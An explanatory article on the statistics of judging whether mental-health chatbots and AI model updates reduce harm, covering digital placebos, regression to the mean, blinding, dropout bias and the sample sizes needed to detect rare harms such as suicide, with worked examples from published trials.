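A digital placebo is a sham product that resembles the tested one but lacks its supposed active part. People who use one often improve, and researchers loosely call this the digital placebo effect. The improvement can have at least five sources, only some of which involve the sham.

People who believe that an app will help them may feel better, or report feeling better, because of that belief. Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021), in *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo Mental Health*, tried to create this belief with a program that did nothing. For 20 days, 132 healthy students spent two minutes a day with a green picture or a supposed sound they could not hear. The researchers told some students that green light and soft tones act on brain regions involved in unpleasant emotions. Some students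 took selfies and received invented feedback that their mood had improved. Overall, faith in the program declined, but it declined least among students who received both the explanation and the feedback and, surprisingly, among those who received neither. Expectations are evidently hard to control, so a lab should ask participants what they expect instead of assuming that two groups expect the same.

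Attention can help too. An app that sends daily prompts and asks how someone is feeling gives them a routine and perhaps a sense that somebody cares. Being measured is a separate influence, because a person who answers questions about their mood every week may start to notice patterns, decide to see a doctor, or get tired of the questions and answer them differently.

Natural recovery would happen without any app or questionnaire. Many bad periods end by themselves, and people tend to look for help or join a study during one.

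Regression to the mean is a statistical effect of choosing people because their scores are extreme. Part of a very high depression score is usually temporary, such as a bad night or an argument that morning, and it is unlikely to recur on the day of the next questionnaire. If scores in the whole population are stable over time, the expected second score is roughly

*μ* + *r*(*x* − *μ*)

where *x* is the person's first score, *μ* is the population's average and *r* is the correlation between first and second scores. Suppose a chatbot's users average 6 on the PHQ-9 and *r* is 0.7. Users who score 16 will then average 13 the next time, a fall of three points although the users as a whole have not changed. (In practice this overlaps with natural recovery, since a short bad period also lowers *r*.) The formula works in the other direction as well. Users who score 0 will average 1.8 the next time,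 so a lab that followed only its happiest users might wrongly conclude that it was harming them.

Any randomized control group accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, because both groups experience them equally. The effect of being measured cancels out if both groups answer the same questions on the same schedule. To cancel out the effect of attention, the control group needs something that takes similar time and effort. The effect of expectation cancels out only if both groups expect the same benefit, which usually means that people can't tell which product they have.

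### How much people improve with a sham

*Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, October 2026) combined the results of 30 blinded trials that compared a digital health product with a sham and measured depression with the PHQ-9. The analysis covers 5,680 participants, apparently only those in the sham groups, since the trials had nearly 12,000 people in total. Depression in the sham groups improved by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), which is 2.2 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5 points.

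People with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder improved by 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 for people who weren't patients. Sham groups with higher starting scores also improved more, by about 0.05 standard deviations per extra point. Hosono and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

The 0.44 is the improvement over time within the sham groups. The analysis had no untreated groups, so nobody can calculate from it how much of that improvement the shams caused. Some or even all of it might have happened if the participants had never opened an app. It would be wrong to cite 0.44 as the effect of a digital placebo, or to subtract it from another study's result to find the "real" effect of that study's product.

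A similar confusion could arise with *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which pooled ten studies and found that these chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. That number is close to 0.44, but it doesn't mean that the chatbots were no better than a sham. It is a difference between groups, so any improvement in the control groups has already been subtracted. (For anxiety, the chatbots had no significant effect.)

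Results also varied widely around the average. Judging by the spread that Hosono and colleagues report, the sham group in a new trial might get anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations worse to 1.2 better. One reason may be that "sham" covers very different products. In 17 of the trials, the researchers replaced the active content with something neutral, such as general health information. In others they removed it, weakened it, or swapped it for an unrelated program that might have benefits of its own. In nine trials, only the researchers were blinded, so participants may have known they had the sham. A lab therefore can't rely on a published estimate of the placebo effect and has to run its own control group.

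### Therabot and the waiting list

The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. It included 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to get access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

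Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups of patients, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), gave more prominence to another result, a 51% average reduction in symptoms among users with depression. This is a before-and-after figure for Therabot users only, so it includes natural recovery, regression to the mean and everything else that would have happened on the waiting list. For comparison, psychiatric patients given a sham treatment improve by an average of 0.69 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 5, that would be a reduction of about 23% for someone who started at 15 on the PHQ-9.

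The randomized comparison is much better evidence, but it can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapeutic content from the effects of expectation and attention. Users knew they had the new AI therapist and spent about six hours with it. Staff also watched over them, correcting Therabot's inappropriate replies and stepping in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. People on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet, and some may have put off seeking other help because Therabot was coming. They would then do worse than they would have in ordinary life, which would make Therabot look better. The FDA's outside advisers also had doubts about waiting lists.

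Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, also compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so he was comparing its participants with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill at the start. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future studies include an active control and a similar amount of in-person therapy.

The trial supports the claim that people do better with a closely supervised Therabot than while waiting for it. A lab could not cite the trial as evidence that an update had made a chatbot safer, because no group used an earlier version.

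### A sham app for suicidal thoughts

An Australian trial shows the value of a good sham app as a comparison. In *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, Torok, McGillivray and colleagues (2024) tested LifeBuoy, an app that teaches people aged 17 to 24 to manage suicidal thoughts. Of the 692 participants, 230 received LifeBuoy, 229 received LifeBuoy with extra material meant to keep them using it, and 233 received a sham app. The extra material made no difference, so the researchers combined the two LifeBuoy groups.

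The sham looked and worked like LifeBuoy and took about as much effort, but its lessons covered general topics such as the benefits of having goals. Both apps appeared as "LifeBuoy" in the app stores. Participants knew they would get one of two apps being evaluated, but not which one they had.

The researchers measured suicidal thoughts on a scale from 0 to 50, where higher is worse.

| | Start | 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |
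|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeBuoy | 26.2 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Sham app | 26.7 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 20.0 |

After 30 days, suicidal thoughts had fallen by about a fifth in both groups, and LifeBuoy had no detectable advantage over the sham app (p = 0.88). Without the sham, the researchers might have credited LifeBuoy with the entire fall. A clear difference appeared at 60 days and had narrowed but not disappeared by 120. By then the LifeBuoy groups had improved by 9.8 points and the sham group by 6.7, so about two thirds of the improvement would probably have occurred with the sham.

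Suicide attempts and self-harm did not differ detectably between the groups. At 120 days, 5.1% of respondents in each group had attempted suicide in the past month. Fewer LifeBuoy users than sham users reported going to hospital after self-harm or a suicide attempt during the trial (4% versus 9%), but this comparison is based on 42 people. Torok and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about ten times as many participants in each group to detect a change in repeated self-harm.

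The sham contained the same safety plan, mood tracker and distraction activities as LifeBuoy, partly to make it convincing. The trial therefore measured the effect of LifeBuoy's lessons and couldn't show whether the safety plan helps. A lab could test a doubtful safeguard in the same way, for example by showing one group reminders to take a break and the other equally frequent notices about a harmless feature.

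### A diary, ordinary life and another student

For a claim about loneliness, the most relevant comparison may be with whatever the chatbot replaces. In the study of first-semester students described earlier, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, but by only about 2% among those who used the AI friend or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A comparison with the journal alone would make the chatbot look harmless, even if it was replacing conversations with other students that would have reduced loneliness more.

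The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many opportunities to meet people and that an AI companion might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person. Another student is the wrong comparator for that user, who has no such person to talk to.

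*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a much larger French experiment. For 28 days, one group had been asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, about half of them in the control group, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those who talked to the AI enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often.

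By contrast, smaller trials that compared chatbots with word games or a journal found no overall effect on loneliness. The French study may have been large enough to detect a small harm that the others missed. But the choice of comparator could also matter, because a daily word game takes up time that people might otherwise spend with friends, just as a chatbot does, and comparing the two hides the effect of that lost time. If so, a lab could make its chatbot look safer by choosing a control activity that is equally isolating.

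Expectation is another possible explanation, since it can do harm as well as good. French participants who had read that chatbots make people lonely might have paid more attention to their loneliness or reported more of it. Expectation would be a weaker explanation for the extra dinners alone, although participants reported those themselves too.

### Distressed users tend to improve anyway

A lab that wants to show that harm has fallen will naturally look at its most distressed users, whose scores are the most likely to improve without any safeguard. In the Australian trial, 47% of the sham group had harmed themselves in the month before the study, compared with 34% of those who answered the last survey 120 days later. A company that gave its users only the sham could have reported that self-harm fell by more than a quarter.

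Some developers still test chatbots without a comparison group. In a pilot by the company Slingshot AI, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health. A pilot like this can establish whether people are willing to use a product, but not whether they would have felt any worse without it.

The same problem arises if a lab tracks conversations instead of questionnaires. If it flagged 1,000 users for signs of suicidal planning in the week before an update, it might find that only 400 still showed such signs a month later. The update wouldn't have caused all of that 60% drop, because some of the 600 were in a crisis that passed, some were false alarms, and some stopped confiding in the chatbot. If the lab had flagged 1,000 users in the same way and left them on the old model, perhaps 420 would still show signs a month later. The update would then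 have reduced the number by about 5%, from 420 to 400.

A lab with a holdout can make this comparison easily, as long as it applies the same flagging rule to both groups before the update. A lab without one should at least compare all users before and after the change, rather than follow those who were worst off. OpenAI's October 2025 traffic figures compare the replies of two models instead of following the same people, so they avoid regression to the mean among distressed users, though they have other weaknesses.

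### Whether users can tell which model they have

Comparing an update with the previous model offers the best chance of blinding. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, among 160 adults over two weeks. The older version followed fixed rules, while the newer one used a language model for parts of the conversation.

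At the end, 66% of people with the new version correctly identified it, compared with 34% of people with the old one. If everyone had to choose one of the two, then 66% of each group guessed that they had the new version, so people's guesses didn't depend on which version they had. The blinding had worked, even though the two versions performed differently. Users confirmed that the new version had understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the old one, but they were about equally satisfied with both.

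None of these participants had used Woebot before, and Campellone and colleagues restricted what the language model could do. People who have talked to one model for months are much harder to keep unaware of a change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users quickly complained that the new model had lost the old one's manner and their private language, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the change and found that 402 (27%) expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o. OpenAI soon brought the model back, then retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

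These users knew from OpenAI's announcement that the model had changed, so their complaints don't prove they would have noticed in a blind test. The complaints do suggest which updates a lab could conceal. Most people would never notice a safeguard that affects only replies to messages about suicide, because they never send such messages. A version that is colder, less flattering or quicker to end a conversation is harder to conceal because it changes every exchange, and users can see a banner or break reminder. Blinding is also easier with new users, and when a lab releases both versions under the same name without announcing what differs. Participants can agree in advance to receive one of several versions without learning which, as they did in Australia.

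Emotional dependence is an especially difficult harm to study. The obvious remedy is to change how the chatbot talks, which regular users will notice. Dependence is also usually measured with questionnaires, and users' expectations can easily influence their answers. A person who resents losing a favourite model may report feeling worse about everything. It matters less if users guess which version they were given when the outcomes are suicide attempts or hospital admissions taken from medical records.

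To check its blinding, a lab can ask participants which version they think they have and how much they expect it to help. It should ask within the first few days, because later on, participants who have improved may assume they have the better version. If participants can tell which version they have, the lab can still compare the two groups, but the result will combine the safeguard's effect with users' feelings about the change. For some claims that is the right thing to measure, because users will also know about the change after release, and any distress at losing the old model is one of the update's harms.

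## Dropout and the users who are never measured

People who resent losing a favourite model may stop using the chatbot, ignore the lab's surveys, or both. Attrition, the loss of participants before anyone has measured their outcome, always makes a study less precise and can also make its result wrong. If the people who drop out are the ones who were harmed, an update can look safer only because the lab has lost touch with them.

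### Leaving the product and leaving the study

*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) distinguishes people who stop using a product from people who stop answering the researchers' questions. The two often go together, because people who lose interest in an app tend to lose interest in its questionnaires, but someone can do one without the other. In Kuta's comparison of ChatMind and ChatGPT, only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, yet 64% answered the follow-up survey. In the LifeBuoy trial (Torok and colleagues), 92% of participants downloaded their app, but 43% did not answer the last survey.

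When people stop using a product, a trial measures a smaller effect. *Attrition Revisited*, a study of an online alcohol program, notes that the smaller effect understates the product's potential. A lab can still survey people who quit and count them in their original group, as a holdout requires, but it can't do this with people who have stopped answering surveys.

Missing answers do little damage if they are missing by chance. If a server fault randomly deletes 30% of the surveys, the rest still give the right rate of harm, only less precisely, even if it deletes 30% in one group and 60% in the other. The measured rate can be wrong when the outcome itself affects who answers, for example because some participants are too depressed to fill in a form, are in hospital or have died.

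### How many people disappear

Torok and colleagues describe their losses as typical of digital mental health trials, for which they give an average dropout of about 47%. They cite *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020), which combined 18 trials with 3,336 participants. The observed dropout rate in those trials was 26.2%. The higher figure, 47.8%, is an estimate that corrects for publication bias, the tendency for some kinds of results to remain unpublished. The correction adds hypothetical studies to fill a gap in the pattern of published results. The estimate also covers only apps for depression.

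Chatbot trials seem to lose fewer people. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 trials and found that about 22% of people assigned to a chatbot dropped out, with 18% dropping out in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. A newer review of 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety found losses of 18.6% at the end of treatment and 28.4% at later follow-up, according to HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025). These averages are a poor guide to any single trial, since the plausible range for losses at follow-up in a new trial ran from 3% to 84%.

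*Digitally managing depression* (Kandola, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with dropout near the high end of the range for its length. The trial randomized 908 people with symptoms of depression to either juli, an app that tracks mood, sleep and activity and suggests healthier habits, or a version that only asked them to rate their mood each day. The researchers expected 26% to drop out, but 246 people (27%) had left by week 2 and 452 (49.78%) by week 8. The researchers kept recruiting until enough people had finished, which made the result more precise but did not show what had happened to the people who left.

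The two groups also shrank at different rates. Between weeks 2 and 8, the number of people answering fell from 322 to 200 in the juli group and from 340 to 256 in the control group. Smaller imbalances are common. Across the 169 trials in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, dropout averaged 28.0% with the tested app and 23.7% in the comparison groups. The imbalance was much larger in *Efficacy of micro-video psychological training camp for reducing depression and anxiety*, where 36% of the training group dropped out, compared with 8% of the control group.

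HCPLive reports that people given an app tend to drop out more than people on a waiting list, but not clearly more than people given a placebo app. This is another reason for a lab to compare its update with the previous model, because both groups then have a similar product and similar demands on their time. Dropout rates may still differ if users dislike one version.

### How dropout can create a false improvement

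Suppose a lab randomly assigns 1,000 people to its old model and 1,000 to its new one. The update has no effect on harm, and 40 people in each group (4%) are harmed. With the old model, 30% of people ignore the final survey, whether or not they were harmed. With the new one, 30% of the unharmed ignore it, but 60% of the harmed do. Perhaps the new model responds to a crisis by giving a helpline number and changing the subject, and people who felt dismissed want nothing more to do with the lab.

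| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who come to harm | 40 | 40 |
| Harmed people who answer | 28 | 16 |
| Unharmed people who answer | 672 | 672 |
| Everyone who answers | 700 | 688 |
| Harm rate among those who answer | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Dropout | 30.0% | 31.2% |

Harm appears to have fallen by about 42%, although the same number of people came to harm with the new model as with the old one. The overall dropout rates are nearly identical, so checking them would not reveal the problem. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would be more misleading, because the lab would expect the same false reduction but could not plausibly attribute it to chance.

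In general, the rate of harm that a survey finds is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the true rate, *a* is the share of harmed people who answer and *b* is the share of unharmed people who answer. When harm is rare, this is close to *p* × *a*/*b*. The comparison between two models is therefore roughly right if *a*/*b* is the same for both. If 60% of harmed people had ignored the survey in both groups, for example, each group would have shown a rate of 2.3%. The lab would have correctly concluded that the update made no difference, but anyone using the 2.3% to judge whether the remaining harm was acceptable would have been misled.

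Dropout can also make a harmless update look harmful. If the old model had driven harmed people away instead, harm would have seemed to rise by 72%, and the lab might have withdrawn the update.

### Whether the people who leave are worse off

In several studies, the people who dropped out were worse off at the start. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes a trial with 285 participants. Those who dropped out by the one-month follow-up started with an average PHQ-9 depression score of 9.6, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed. More of the dropouts came from the chatbot group, and the researchers did not ask why they left.

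People who improve during a study also seem less likely to drop out. Hamitouche (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, reanalysed two trials of depression apps with about 2,200 participants, half of whom never responded after the first questionnaires. Among the rest, people whose depression improved by at least five points were about 22% less likely to stop responding at any given time. Part of this link may be an artefact, because the analysis classified people by their last score, and those who kept responding longer had more time to improve.

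A lab still can't assume it knows which way dropout skews its results. In *Engagement and Effectiveness of a Healthy-Coping Intervention via Chatbot for University Students*, dropout was highest among the least anxious students. Five of the ten with minimal anxiety left, compared with five of the 14 with severe anxiety. These numbers are tiny, but the reason may be that people who feel fine have little reason to keep using a mental health chatbot.

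### What analysis can repair

The standard protection against bias from dropout is to analyse everyone the researchers randomized, called intention-to-treat analysis. The main analysis in the juli trial covered only the 456 people who answered in week 8 and found depression scores 0.94 points lower with juli (p = 0.045). When Kandola and colleagues included everyone who had answered in week 2 and estimated the missing scores, the difference was 0.78 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.063). It was also not significant among all 908 people randomized.

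The estimate barely changed, but a company that reported only the first analysis could have announced a proven benefit. The trial tells us even less about harm. The odds of getting worse did not differ detectably between the groups, but the confidence interval ran from 62% lower with juli to 81% higher, and it covers only the people who stayed. Kandola and colleagues call juli "low-risk" without knowing how the half who dropped out were doing.

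Intention to treat doesn't supply the missing answers, so a lab has to assume something about them. Assuming that everyone who disappeared was fine would give harm rates of 2.8% and 1.6% in the example above, which is still a false reduction of 43%. Another old approach is to reuse each person's last answer. If someone reported feeling well in week 2, stopped answering, and attempted suicide in week 5, the lab would still record them as feeling well. Drug trials increasingly use better methods, according to *Digital therapeutics for mental health* (Nwosu, Boardman and colleagues, 2022).

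Multiple imputation is one way to handle missing answers. A computer fills each gap with a plausible value, based on similar people who did answer, and repeats this many times with different random draws. The variation between the completed versions shows how much uncertainty the gaps add. The usual form of the method assumes that, among people with the same recorded history, whether someone answers is unrelated to their outcome. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", although whether an answer is missing can depend on anything the researchers have recorded.

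In the example, imputation would fail if the lab had recorded nothing that predicted harm. It would give the new model's missing users the same 2.3% rate as those who answered, so the false reduction would remain. It would do much better if weekly check-ins had shown people getting worse before they dropped out, because it could match them with people who had worsened similarly but stayed. A lab should therefore ask a few short questions often instead of many at the end. Even then, it can't prove that the assumption behind imputation holds. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, a trial of online therapy for depression, acknowledges that the assumption may not hold for its own data.

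Worst-case bounds avoid the assumption by covering every possibility. At one extreme, everyone missing from the old model's group came to harm and nobody missing from the new model's group did. At the other, the reverse is true. In the example, the update could have reduced harm by 31.2 percentage points or increased it by 30.0. Apart from chance, the true effect lies between these bounds, but they are too wide to be useful for a harm that affects 4% of people. They could show that a fall from 4.0% to 2.3% was real only if the lab lost no more than about 17 of the 1,000 people in the new model's group.

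A tipping-point analysis calculates how badly the missing users would have to be doing for the conclusion to change. Suppose the old model's missing users came to harm at the same 4% rate as those who answered. The new model's apparent benefit then disappears if 24 of its 312 missing users (7.7%) came to harm, which is 3.3 times the rate among the new model's users who answered. The lab would have to argue that such a large difference is implausible, and in the example it would be wrong. Because the conclusion depends on this judgement, the lab should have outside clinicians decide what is plausible before anyone sees the results.

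The lab can get new evidence about the people who left only by tracing them. It could pick 100 of the 312 at random and try hard to reach them by phone or letter. If it reached them all, about eight would report harm, which would imply about 25 among the 312 and 41 in the whole group. With a sample this small, the true total could be anywhere from about 30 to 60, but even the low end would show that 2.3% was too low. Tracing fails if the harmed people are also the hardest to find. If the lab reached only 70 of the 100, it would again have to guess about the other 30.

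Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it, but some methods change what a trial measures. Nwosu and colleagues describe a trial of an addiction app in which only 12% of the app group dropped out. Participants came to a clinic twice a week and earned an average of $277 in prizes over 12 weeks. The app's advantage disappeared when the prizes stopped. A lab should pay people for answering its questions, not for using its chatbot, and should pay the same amount to those who have stopped using it. Payment doesn't guarantee that people will keep responding. Torok and colleagues gave a $10 voucher for each follow-up survey and still lost 43% of participants by the last one.

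### The Character.AI cohort

*Living with AI Companions* shows how hard it is to follow chatbot users for a year. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with other people, though the effects were small.

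The study lost 63% of its participants, but few of them seem to have refused to answer. The researchers had recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still contact, more than 90% answered. Among the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbot, and a survey inside the app would have missed them.

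Heavy users were less likely to return for the second survey, and so were people with higher well-being. If the missing people were mostly heavy users who were doing well, the remaining sample would make heavy use look more harmful than it is. Dropout may also explain some of the fall in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, because the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned.

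The researchers used a Heckman correction, which tries to account for unrecorded differences between the people who return and the people who don't. First, they estimated each person's chance of returning from their age, gender, relationship status, chatbot use, well-being and number of previously approved tasks on Prolific, among other things. For the analyses of well-being, they then calculated

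*λ* = *φ*(*w*) / *Φ*(*w*)

where *w* is a score for how likely the person was to return, *φ*(*w*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that score and *Φ*(*w*) is the area to its left, which equals the chance of returning. Someone with an 80% chance has a *λ* of 0.35, and someone with a 20% chance has a *λ* of 1.40. A person who returned against the odds probably had some unrecorded reason for doing so. By adding *λ* to the model of well-being, the researchers could estimate whether such reasons went along with better or worse well-being, and adjust for it.

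The correction assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a bell curve. To work reliably, it also needs something that affects whether people return but has no separate link to their well-being. The best candidate is the number of approved tasks on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. But people who take a lot of paid surveys may be short of money or spend more time alone at home, and either could affect their well-being. The researchers say the correction cannot remove all bias from unobserved factors. If a breakdown six months into the study made someone leave Prolific, no survey recorded it, and the correction can only infer its effect from these assumptions.

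### Closed accounts, rivals and deaths

A lab has more data on its users than most researchers have on their participants, but it stops receiving much of that data when a user leaves. The table shows what the lab can observe without a survey.

| What happens to the user | What the lab sees | What could reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| Feels better and no longer needs the chatbot | Messages stop | A survey sent outside the app |
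| Closes the account | A closing date and perhaps a reason, though the user may have deleted the conversations | Permission, given earlier, to stay in contact |
| Moves to a rival | Messages stop or become rarer | A survey that asks about other chatbots |
| Goes to hospital | Messages stop, perhaps for a while | Medical records |
| Dies | Messages stop | A death register, or relatives |

If a lab measures harm by counting alarming messages, a user who dies can look like as much of a success as one who recovers, because both stop sending them. Their last conversations may contain a clue to what happened, but people in danger don't always write about it. The lab should at least publish how many accounts in each group became inactive, and how many of those had shown signs of danger in their last weeks of use.

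If an update drives users to a rival chatbot, the lab should count the harm they come to there, because they would not have been using the rival without the update. Suppose an update halves the rate of harm from 4% to 2% among the 900 distressed users who stay, but drives 100 others to a chatbot where the rate is 8%. The lab's own data would show a 50% reduction. But 18 people who stayed and eight who left would come to harm, 26 in total instead of 40, so the real reduction is 35%.

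Official records, like those in the suicide prevention trial described earlier, could cover people who have left both the product and the study. A lab should ask volunteers for permission to use these records before an update, while they are still users, because tracking people without their consent after they close their accounts would be a serious invasion of privacy. It should also ask for someone to contact if it can't reach them. To find their records, the lab would need their real identities, which many accounts don't contain, and the records would still miss any harm that never came to the attention of a doctor or an official.

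Without records of what happened to participants who stop responding, a report of no deaths means little. Torok and colleagues write that no deaths were reported to them during the LifeBuoy trial, whose participants had all had recent suicidal thoughts. But 299 of the 692 participants did not answer the last survey, and the researchers would have learned of a death in that group only if someone had reported it.

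## How many users it takes to rule out a rare harm

A study that finds no cases of a harm may have been too small or too short to detect one. If Torok and colleagues had traced all 692 participants in the LifeBuoy trial and found everyone alive, the risk of dying within those four months could still have been as high as 1 in 230. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine the results of many studies, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many people it included and for how long.

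### The rule of three

Suppose each user has a probability *p* of coming to harm during a study. The probability that *n* users all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a study without any harm would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a study would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so

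*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley set out in the 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* According to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, every practising surgeon should know it.

The trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants. If none of them had attempted suicide, the upper bound on the risk would be 3/981, or 0.31%. Among a billion ChatGPT users, 0.31% is 3.1 million people.

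The length of a study matters as much as the number of participants. Following 981 people for 28 days adds up to 75 person-years, the same as following 75 people for a year. At a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, researchers would expect 0.01 deaths among them during the study. Even if a chatbot made suicide ten times as common, researchers would have a 90% chance of seeing no suicides.

The bound is also much higher for small groups at special risk. If 1% of the 981 participants had a history of psychosis, the trial would include about ten such people. Even if none of them became psychotic, the chatbot could still harm up to 26% of people with that history. This upper bound comes from the exact equation, because ten people is too few for the 3/*n* shortcut.

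The figure of 3.1 million ChatGPT users attempting suicide every month is an upper bound, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who use an upper bound in later calculations to be cautious may make worse decisions. A lab could also benefit from treating the bound as an estimate. If it took 0.31% as the old model's rate of harm and then measured 0.1% with the new one, it would seem to have cut harm by two thirds, even though the old rate might have been 0.1% or lower.

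Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the data with a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the study. Priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. With no events among 981 people, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives 0.10%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.05%. A prior equivalent to having already seen one case among 10,000 people gives 0.009%. Basing the prior on real information is sensible, but a lab and its critics would probably choose different priors, so the lab should publish the simple upper bound as well.

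### Sample sizes for showing a reduction

To show that an update reduced a rare harm, a lab has to tell two small rates apart. The number of people it needs in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the rate of harm with the old model and *p*₂ the rate with the new one. For the usual 5% significance threshold, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, *z*₂ is 0.84. The first part of the formula then comes to about 7.85. European advice on trials of high-risk medical devices, *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, treats 80% as the minimum.

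Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 1,000 and an update halves it. The part in square brackets is about 0.0015 and the squared difference is 0.00000025, so the lab needs about 47,000 people in each group. With groups that size, the lab would expect 47 cases with the old model and 24 with the new one.

Detecting a change in the suicide rate takes far more users. Gandré, Le Jeannic and colleagues (2020), in *The PRINTEMPS study*, give a French rate of 13.8 per 100,000 people a year. If a lab's users had a rate of 14 and an update cut it by 20%, to 11.2, the lab would have to follow about 2.5 million people in each group for a year to detect the drop. It would expect roughly 350 suicides in the group without the update and 280 in the group with it.

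A 20% cut is also very optimistic. If a chatbot contributes to 1% of its users' suicides and an update prevents half of those, the overall rate falls by only 0.5%. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of users needed, so the lab would need about 4.5 billion people in each group, and the two groups together would exceed the world's population.

| Harm | Rate with the old model | Reduction | People needed per group |
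|---|---|---|---|
| A serious event | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 47,000 |
| Suicide among ordinary users | 14 per 100,000 a year | 20% | 2.5 million |
| Suicide among ordinary users | 14 per 100,000 a year | 0.5% | 4.5 billion |
| Self-harm among high-risk patients | 3% over 18 months | 20% | 11,500 |

These numbers assume that the lab learns every participant's outcome. If it lost contact with 30% of participants at random, it would need 67,000 people per group instead of 47,000. Recruiting more people would not help if those who were harmed were more likely to lose contact.

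One way to need fewer people is to count suicide attempts as well as deaths. Gandré and colleagues did so when they planned a trial of local campaigns to promote StopBlues, a suicide prevention app. They expected attempts and deaths together to affect 0.215% of people a year, about 15 times the rate of deaths alone. Detecting a fall to 0.190% would still have taken 1,229,350 people in two groups. (They used a stricter significance threshold because they were comparing two kinds of campaign with no campaign.)

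They also had to randomize whole areas instead of individuals, which requires more people because residents of the same area tend to have similar outcomes. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the average number of people in an area and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 138,172 people per area, even a *ρ* of 0.00001 multiplies the required number by 2.4. The plan therefore covered 34 areas with more than 4 million adults. A lab that releases an update region by region faces the same problem.

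Much of the appeal of surrogates is that they allow smaller trials. The European device advice cites estimates that a coronary stent trial needs 150 to 300 patients if it measures a surrogate, but 1,500 to 3,000 if it measures what happens to patients.

### Ruling out an excess of harm

A lab that cannot show a reduction in harm may still be able to show that its chatbot adds little. It first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in harm that would still count as acceptably safe. The product passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

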